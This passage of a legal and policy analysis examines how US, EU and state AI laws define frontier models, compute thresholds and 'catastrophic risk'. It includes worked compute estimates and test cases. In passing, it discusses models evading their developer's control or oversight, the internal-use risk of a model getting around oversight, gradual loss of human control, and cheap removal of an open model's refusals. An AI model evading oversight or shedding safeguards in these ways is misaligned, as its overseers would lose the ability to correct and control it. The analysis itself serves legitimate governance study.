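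### What followed the August deadline

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the framework. Two days later a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. The official replied that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

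Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the document describes a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. It also includes a clause stating that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

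This description doesn't match the order, whose test concerns cyber capability and applies to any AI model, open or closed. The reported framework refers to national security risks in general and excludes open models, so an open-weight model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. The open-weight chatbot, the clearest case under Biden's definition, would also fall outside it.

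Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that administration officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models. One practical defence of the exclusion is that the best open models are often Chinese, and Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that voluntary review before release "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But American companies could submit their open models before publishing the weights, so this doesn't explain why those models are left out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another motive, that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from China.

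The definition seemed no firmer by September. Sources in a second *Scoop* (2026) from Axios listed the definition of covered frontier models as an open question. The White House had not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so companies were working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition as the government telling developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

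The NSA may want access to more models than the threshold would cover. On 27 August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported remarks by the agency's deputy director. If the agency got access to every model, the designation would matter much less for deciding which ones it reviewed.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things the public did not know. The White House said the agencies had met their deadline, but they had not publicly defined the term.

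### A public definition and a secret one

Anyone could read Biden's definition and dispute its terms. Developers could check their models' parameter counts against it, researchers could point out that it excluded small biological models, and members of Congress could object to the phrase "easily modified". But a company with a borderline model might still not know whether the model qualified, even after studying the text.

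A classified threshold could be much more exact, such as a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks. Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model to stop just below that score, and hostile governments from learning which skills the NSA can measure. The agency could replace the tasks as models improved, without waiting for a new order.

But an exact test is of little use to a company that can't see it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to start assessing their own models' cyber capabilities and to consider obtaining security clearances. A large company can do both, but a small one may not be able to, and it won't know whether it needed to.

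Outsiders also can't check that the test is exact, or that the NSA applies it in the same way to every company. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that the agency could delay a harmless model for no security benefit, or let a dangerous one through. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests. They would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. This would help make testing consistent, but it wouldn't give developers notice, because they still couldn't predict the result.

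De Mooy's main concern is that developers should be able to predict, before training ends, whether their models will face review, perhaps from a public measure of computing or capability that officials update over time. She accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay secret, but she wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence. She takes export control as her example, where the government published the thresholds and kept its assessment methods classified.

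The comparison with export control is imperfect because the maker of an encryption product chooses its key length, whereas developers don't choose a model's hacking skill so precisely, and testers may discover more of it after release. A public screen could still work if officials made it wider than the secret test, so that every company likely to face review was warned, even if some turned out not to need the warning.

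How much the secrecy matters depends on whether the framework is really voluntary. Levi and colleagues call the American approach "comparatively light-touch" and note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, although they think doing so could put companies at a disadvantage for government contracts. The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access for nineteen days, according to De Mooy. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

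The export controls came from a power separate from the order, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its product for weeks will not treat the next request as optional, so fair notice matters almost as much for these requests as it would for a binding rule.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also objects to the choice of agency. She said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Biden's order had given much of this work to the Commerce Department and its standards institute.

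### The word "frontier"

"Frontier" has at least three meanings in these texts. Anderljung and colleagues tied it to possible danger, and California ties it to the amount of computing used in training. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". The reported framework's "state-of-the-art" seems close to the Center's definition.

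A relative benchmark measures a model's rank, which is a poor measure of its danger. A model that can break into hospital networks in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, even if a dozen better models have pushed it off the frontier by then. A rule that covers only frontier models keeps officials' attention on new abilities, which are the least understood, but it ends scrutiny of older models while their abilities are spreading.

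Gina Helfrich argues in *The Harms of Terminology* (2024) that people should stop using the term "frontier AI". She objects partly to the metaphor, which recalls the colonial frontier and the people whose land settlers took. In her view, the word presents AI development as exploration of empty territory and flatters the companies doing it.

Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "frontier" to avoid confusion with the EU's wider "general-purpose AI", although "highly capable model" might have done this without the metaphor. The word's associations make little legal difference in a statute that defines the term. A California developer, for example, would have the same duties if the statute used a different word. The associations matter more under Executive Order 14409, because companies have no public definition and must guess from the word itself which models the government means.

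## Training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capability

Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, but its reporting duties began at a set amount of training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California and the EU rely on the same measure. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous capabilities.

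Using compute in this way rests on two assumptions. The first is that more compute produces a more capable model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces this to "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors fall at a steady rate as its developer adds compute and data. Governments could therefore roughly forecast a model's general ability from the compute and data used to train it. They could also see who was preparing a large training run, because such runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. But scaling laws forecast average performance, and Caputo notes that models occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted.

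The other assumption is that a more capable model is more dangerous. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), supporters of compute thresholds expect capable models to be more widely used and relied on, and to do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue misaligned objectives. Alignment enters the reasoning only through this concern about misaligned objectives. The threshold itself does not distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one trained with the same amount of compute.

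The EU also had a practical reason to use training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission could not draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

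### The thresholds and their legal effect

| Instrument | Threshold | Legal effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Developer reports to the federal government | Commerce Secretary could replace the figure |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Same reporting duty | Same |
| Executive Order 14110 | Computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | Owner reports the cluster | Same |
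| EU guidelines | 10^23 operations, for models that generate language, images or video | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Unusual models can fall on either side |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk | Developer can rebut it; Commission can add models below the line |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Also a safety framework and risk assessments | None |

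Caputo points out that the Biden administration meant its figures to apply only until the Commerce Secretary set others. The threshold for clusters fits the one for models. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, although real training runs achieve much less than a cluster's theoretical speed. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, so its drafters evidently accepted that the same amount of computing can carry very different risks depending on the training data.

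SB 53 has the most rigid threshold. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers no way to show that a model above 10^26 operations is harmless, and gives officials no power to add a dangerous model below it. The legislature acknowledged the second gap in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might require another law.

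In the EU, crossing 10^25 operations shifts the burden of proof to the developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification doesn't postpone them. Meyers and colleagues point out that, under the Act, such arguments are meant to succeed only "exceptionally".

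The lower EU threshold, 10^23 operations, helps to identify general-purpose models, whose developers have documentation and copyright duties. The threshold appears only in the guidelines, which don't bind developers or the courts. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech. The model exceeds the threshold and generates text, but its purpose is too narrow for it to count as general-purpose. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify.

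Officials had first proposed 10^22 operations. They raised the figure tenfold and added the condition about types of output, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the higher figure and another 126 that might be.

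### A worked example

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then by six. Six is roughly the number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

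Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the amount of text that Caputo reports for leading models:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American thresholds, but it is 63 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so the developer must meet the basic EU duties. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, but its training compute is only about a third of California's threshold for frontier models. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 110 billion parameters and California's threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

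The formula also shows where the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from. Training a model with one billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the guidelines' eight reference models, which have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

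The biological design model from the previous section, with 3 billion parameters, would have to be trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach the order's special, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. That is probably more than any collection of viral genomes contains. The model was too small to meet the order's definition, and its training could well have fallen below the reporting threshold too.

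The estimate is lower for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model with 400 billion parameters used 40 billion per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would drop below the EU's systemic-risk line. The design became more common after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build strong models cheaply, as Meyers and colleagues describe.

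### Fine-tuning and later changes

According to the text of SB 53 at AGORA, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 7 × 10^25 operations to train it further, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model.

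The law is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on legal documents using a tiny fraction of that compute. The result appears to count as a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. If that means only the firm's own computing, the firm has used too little to have any obligations under the law.

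Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The company then has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, it may use one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that few current modifications are expected to reach one-third.

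The rule spares thousands of small businesses from regulation meant for model developers. It also leaves out the removal of an open model's refusals, which matters a great deal for safety but may take very little compute. Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, even if it reasonably reflects how much a full training run adds to a model's ability.

### What the revenue test adds

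SB 53's $500 million revenue test separates companies by their ability to pay for compliance. Because the test counts affiliates' revenue, a model developer with few sales of its own can meet the threshold through a rich parent company. An independent developer that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing doesn't meet it, however large its model.

Besides writing a safety framework, large developers, those above the revenue line, must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The framework must address this internal-use risk too, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

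This last duty fits badly with a revenue test. A company that keeps a powerful model in-house to do AI research may have little revenue because it isn't selling the model. It may also run a greater risk of the model evading its staff's control, since it relies on the model for sensitive work. Yet SB 53 would not require a company with so little revenue to publish a framework for preventing such evasion.

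The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is hardly behind the frontier, so in practice the revenue test mainly protects small companies that have reached it.

### Where compute and capability come apart

Reasoning models are the most direct challenge to compute thresholds. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which improves their results on hard problems without changing their weights. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 7 × 10^15. That is tiny next to the training run, but a billion such answers would take more computing than the training did. The thresholds count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computing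 it uses to reason at run time. Caputo thinks the EU could include run-time computing only by stretching the phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" a long way.

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, twenty times what leading models then used. He acknowledged disagreement over whether scaling up pretraining had reached its limit, but warned that capabilities might keep improving even if pretraining stopped growing.

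Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have given more attention to GPT-4.5, the older and generally weaker model.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", causes a different problem. The student can approach the teacher's performance at a fraction of the cost. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate, far below the systemic-risk threshold, even if the teacher was far above it. Meyers and colleagues argue that the student probably inherits the teacher's risks.

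The EU has partly closed this gap. When a developer distils its own model, the Commission treats the result as part of the original model's life cycle, so the duties continue, but this rule doesn't apply if another company does the distilling. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, so some of the compute used by the teacher model might count towards the distilled model's total. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, directly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

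Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold more gradually. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028, and SB 53 would not cover a new model trained with only that much. A threshold in dollars, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, weakens even faster because cheaper chips also let a developer buy more operations for the same $100 million.

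Developers can also combine several small models into one product. Meyers and colleagues describe systems that divide work among specialised models and together achieve general-purpose abilities. Each model might be well below every compute threshold, and neither the EU nor California adds up their training compute.

Meyers and colleagues also object that companies and officials will spend effort calculating compute, or gaming the figure, when they should be studying the models. Their paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, as part of a project supported by Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, though the centre states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. The objection is stronger against SB 53, where the compute figure is conclusive, than against the EU's presumption, which a developer can contest with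 evidence about the model itself.

### Filters, designation and updates

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Meyers and colleagues cite, recommend compute thresholds as a way to find models that deserve closer study. Like other supporters, they don't claim that compute measures danger, and they accept that thresholds will become less useful if the scaling laws stop holding. Some false alarms are acceptable, since a harmless model only has to undergo an assessment. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then examines it.

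Meyers and colleagues accept the threshold as a way to get the EU system started. They expect the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to rely less on the threshold as it gains experience, because only a manageable number of companies make models that might pose systemic risk. Caputo is less hopeful. He argues that an office with limited staff needs a clear cutoff, so the threshold will probably matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

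The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold of 10^25 training operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This designation power could cover a distilled model or one that gains most of its ability from reasoning at run time. But officials have to know about the model first, and its developer has no duty to notify them.

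The AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds as technology changes. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new statute.

By April 2026, experts and several EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Because training runs had kept growing, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models was about to cover many more, which is close to the opposite of the problem Caputo feared.

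The Commission therefore has reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models grow. But a higher threshold would exclude models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations even though their abilities hadn't changed, while better algorithms were making smaller training runs more productive. The Commission could address both problems by raising the threshold and individually designating models below it that still pose systemic risk, provided that the AI Office could find them.

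The threshold of 10^25 operations, which lawmakers chose in 2023, appears to have remained unchanged as of December 2026. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July postponed many other duties but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models, including those whose models are just above the threshold (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

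### Defining the frontier without a number

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold. It is easy to measure, hard to game and independent of any training method. It suits harms that grow as more people use a model, such as bad medical advice, but not the dangers that alignment researchers and the drafters of SB 53 had in mind. One user may be enough to build a weapon, and a model that evades control inside its developer's offices may have no outside users.

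A more ambitious alternative is to define the frontier by capability alone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, does this "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". Its definition covers models at the frontier of capability in general or specialised fields, as well as agents and groups of agents built on them. A small biological design model, or a combination of small models, would count if it was among the best at its task. What counts can also change when a developer gives an agent new tools or permissions.

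This definition handles every hard case that a compute threshold gets wrong, but it only has to mark out the subject of a report. A company reading it as law couldn't tell how close a model must be to the best one, who makes the comparison, or whether its own model would still count as frontier after a competitor's next release. As a partial answer, the World Internet Conference proposes testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Governments would need to be able to run or check those tests, but in the report's assessment of 24 countries, most were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

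## "Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk": existential risk restated as deaths and dollars

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers a law covers, and a separate definition determines which harms they have to consider. In California, supporters of regulation often spoke of human extinction, but the bills measured harm in casualties and property damage from the first draft. Even SB 1047's opening findings, which created no duties, mentioned weapons of mass destruction but not extinction.

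### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relied on the term "hazardous capability". This meant that people could use a model to enable any of these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
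- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

"Critical harm" was at first only a label for the harms on this list. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", one large enough for the bill to apply. If a model could teach a novice to culture a pathogen, its developer would have had to compare that novice with one who had only a library, a search engine and smaller models. On this wording, a developer couldn't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model offered the same help.

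SB 1047's definition included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. It set no limit on how much effort the modification could take, whereas Biden's executive order covered a model that people could "easily" modify to make it dangerous.

The term mattered because of an exemption described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing. A developer could avoid many of the bill's safeguards by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability.

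The early list counted deaths only when a weapon caused them. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of patients, but did only $50 million of damage, would have qualified only under the final item about comparable threats. By June, the bill also counted mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crime, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

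The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, defined "critical harm" as any of the listed harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model. It dropped the earlier comparison with a world without covered models and instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

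The final text's exclusion was narrower than the February text's comparison because it applied only to information. If a model ran an attack that existing hacking software could have run just as well, the developer could have argued under the February text that the model made little difference, but under the final text would have had to argue that the model had not "materially enabled" the harm.

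SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", so a court might have set the minimum at ten deaths or at a thousand. The bill was much more exact about money, with a $500 million damage threshold that would have been adjusted for inflation every year, to the nearest $100.

### SB 53's definition, phrase by phrase

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 used "critical harm". SB 53 includes the likelihood of harm in the definition itself, whereas SB 1047 addressed it in the bill's duties, which concerned "unreasonable" risks of critical harm.

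The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, starts with a "foreseeable and material risk" but defines neither adjective. American courts often consider foreseeability in negligence cases, where they ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. "Material" usually means significant enough to affect a decision. A one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths would surely be material, and a one-in-a-billion chance would not, but the law doesn't specify whether one in a thousand would be, or whether a smaller probability can be material when more lives are at stake. The last question matters for extinction because people who worry about it often argue that even a small chance deserves attention.

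A catastrophic risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose one before its release, for example if a thief could copy the stored weights.

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model doesn't have to be the only or main cause. If trained chemists use a model to solve a step in making a nerve agent after failing at that step for months, the model has probably made a material contribution. If it only corrects the spelling in their notes, it hasn't. A model that saves them a week is harder to classify. SB 1047's phrase, "caused or materially enabled", arguably required a closer connection, since "enabled" suggests that the harm depended on the model's help.

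To qualify, the harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Harm to people isn't added to harm to property, so an incident that kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold.

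Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it should include money stolen from bank accounts. It's less clear whether a factory's lost income counts if a cyberattack stops production without damaging anything.

The harm must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with one of the four kinds of weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's item for other harms of comparable severity. So if a model gives terrorists expert advice on destroying a dam with ordinary explosives, the danger is not a catastrophic risk, even if thousands of people could drown.

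The oversight requirement also excludes many cyberattacks. The July 2025 draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final law covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to find flaws in a power grid's software and write the code to exploit them, but closely directed the attack, SB 53's definition would not cover it, however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered it if the model had given precise instructions.

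SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" a second time, in its whistleblower protections. This definition has the same thresholds and the same list, but refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models, even though the developer's safety framework doesn't have to address that danger.

### From 100 deaths to 50

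The July draft set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. In its analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved of this "high threshold", under which "only the most dire situations are captured". By 5 September, the figure had been lowered to 50.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a new analysis for a hearing on 11 September, gives no reason for halving the death threshold. It lists about a dozen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, such as raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the lower death threshold, which widened the bill. Legislators may have offered that change to supporters in return for the others, but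 the analysis contains no evidence of this.

The property threshold stayed at $1 billion, twice the figure in SB 1047. If the legislature considered the death and property thresholds equally serious, it equated one death with $10 million of damage in July and $20 million in September.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the threshold would be worth about $744 million in 2025 dollars by 2035, so the law would gradually apply to smaller losses.

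### What SB 53 excludes

The most important exclusion from "catastrophic risk" is for risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This fits the advice of the working group Newsom convened after his veto. The group recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

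SB 1047's exclusion applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. SB 53 drops that condition, so an article in a specialist journal may be enough. But SB 53 is stricter about other AI models. SB 1047 let a developer rely on a smaller, uncovered model that provided the same information, while SB 53 doesn't accept any foundation model as an alternative source, whatever its size.

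The September analysis describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that would test this exclusion. Within an hour, students using chatbots had identified four potential pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens and helped find companies that might not screen orders for DNA. Much of this information was probably available in published papers, so a developer could argue that it was public. A regulator could reply that no paper contained all the instructions, and that the law requires "a source" with the information in similar form. The regulator's reading seems better, because the committee justified the bill partly on the ground that a model can combine scattered information and guide a user through it.

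SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that killed 200 people, the risk of those deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk under California law. The exclusion doesn't mention state or foreign governments.

Another exclusion applies when a model works with other software and does not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products. If one program designs a toxin and a language model only translates that program's menus, the language model's developer can cite an explicit exclusion.

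Finally, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. The law includes intangible property, so without this exclusion an investor might have argued that lost share value was covered. A single bad headline can take more than $1 billion off the value of a large company, so harms that alarmed the stock market could easily have met the property threshold.

### The California texts compared, and the laws of New York and Illinois

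| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Harm to people | Mass casualties, from weapons only | Mass casualties | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Harm to property | At least $500 million | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
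| Model's part in the harm | Harm much more difficult without a covered model | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Number of incidents | For cyberattacks, one or several related | For cyberattacks, one or a series | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattack directed by humans | Covered, if on critical infrastructure | Covered, if on critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions | Covered | Not covered |
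| Other harms of similar severity | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

New York's switch from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk" in the RAISE Act may matter less than it seems. In both of its 2025 analyses, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the original RAISE Act and SB 53 defined similar risks in different terms.

Illinois's SB 315 also uses "catastrophic risk", but laws that use the same term can set different thresholds. Even within SB 53, the threshold changed from more than 100 casualties in July to more than 50 in September. A developer that operates in all three states has to compare the figures, the causation wording and the listed conduct in each law.

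### Four test cases

Suppose a model gives a novice expert help with a nerve agent, and the resulting attack kills 49 people. That is below SB 53's threshold, but serious injuries also count, and the attack would probably cause some. Two would bring the total to 51. The definition also covers the risk before the attack. If the same attack could easily have killed 80 people on a busier day, the risk may have been catastrophic even though the outcome was not. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had a good argument that 49 deaths were "mass casualties", but the bill set no number for that term.

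If a model acting without human oversight cheated 200,000 people out of $10,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion. Theft by false pretense is on SB 53's list, but the law requires a single incident, and no single fraud would come close to the threshold. Under the bill's July draft, the frauds could have counted together as a "scheme, or course of conduct". SB 1047 would probably have covered them too, because its provision on autonomous crime didn't require a single incident and its threshold was only $500 million.

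A prosecutor could argue that the "single incident" was the decision to release the model, or the fault that made it start cheating people. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and courts must interpret the act liberally. But the legislature removed the words that would have covered this case, so a court would probably conclude that legislators meant to exclude separate crimes.

Human influence could be lost gradually, as companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems over 20 years. Each step saves money, and nobody dies. Eventually people can't take the decisions back, because they no longer know how to run the power grid, the courts or the banks. Some alignment researchers consider this a route to permanent loss of control. It meets none of SB 53's requirements for a catastrophic risk, because there is no incident, mass injury or loss of property, and the systems were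 given control rather than evading it.

The September analysis summarises the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". Systemic risks include disruption of the labour market and society's dependence on a few models. SB 53's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" but not systemic risks, so the gap in the definition matches the legislature's stated concerns. SB 1047's item on grave harms of comparable severity might have covered a gradual loss of influence, but it concerned "public safety and security", and a court might well have decided that slow political and economic change fell outside it.

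If a model could help someone release a virus that kills everyone, SB 53 puts that risk in the same category as a risk of 51 deaths, which is just over the law's threshold, and the same duties apply. A court can adjust the penalty to the severity of a violation, but only up to $1 million. A large developer can use several tiers of thresholds in its safety framework, so it could give extinction its own tier, but the law doesn't require this.

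A law can only address extinction in advance, since no court would exist afterward to enforce it. SB 53 relies mostly on publication, risk assessment and reporting, so much of it could at least apply before a disaster.

### What the numbers make provable

The main argument for thresholds is that they limit what officials can claim. In a discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, participants debate whether Newsom could get the state's Attorney General to shut down xAI's chatbot Grok over offensive posts. One participant doubts that the Attorney General would win in court, because it would be a stretch to claim that the posts had caused $500 million of damage. A ban on models that "threaten humanity" would have given an ambitious official much more discretion.

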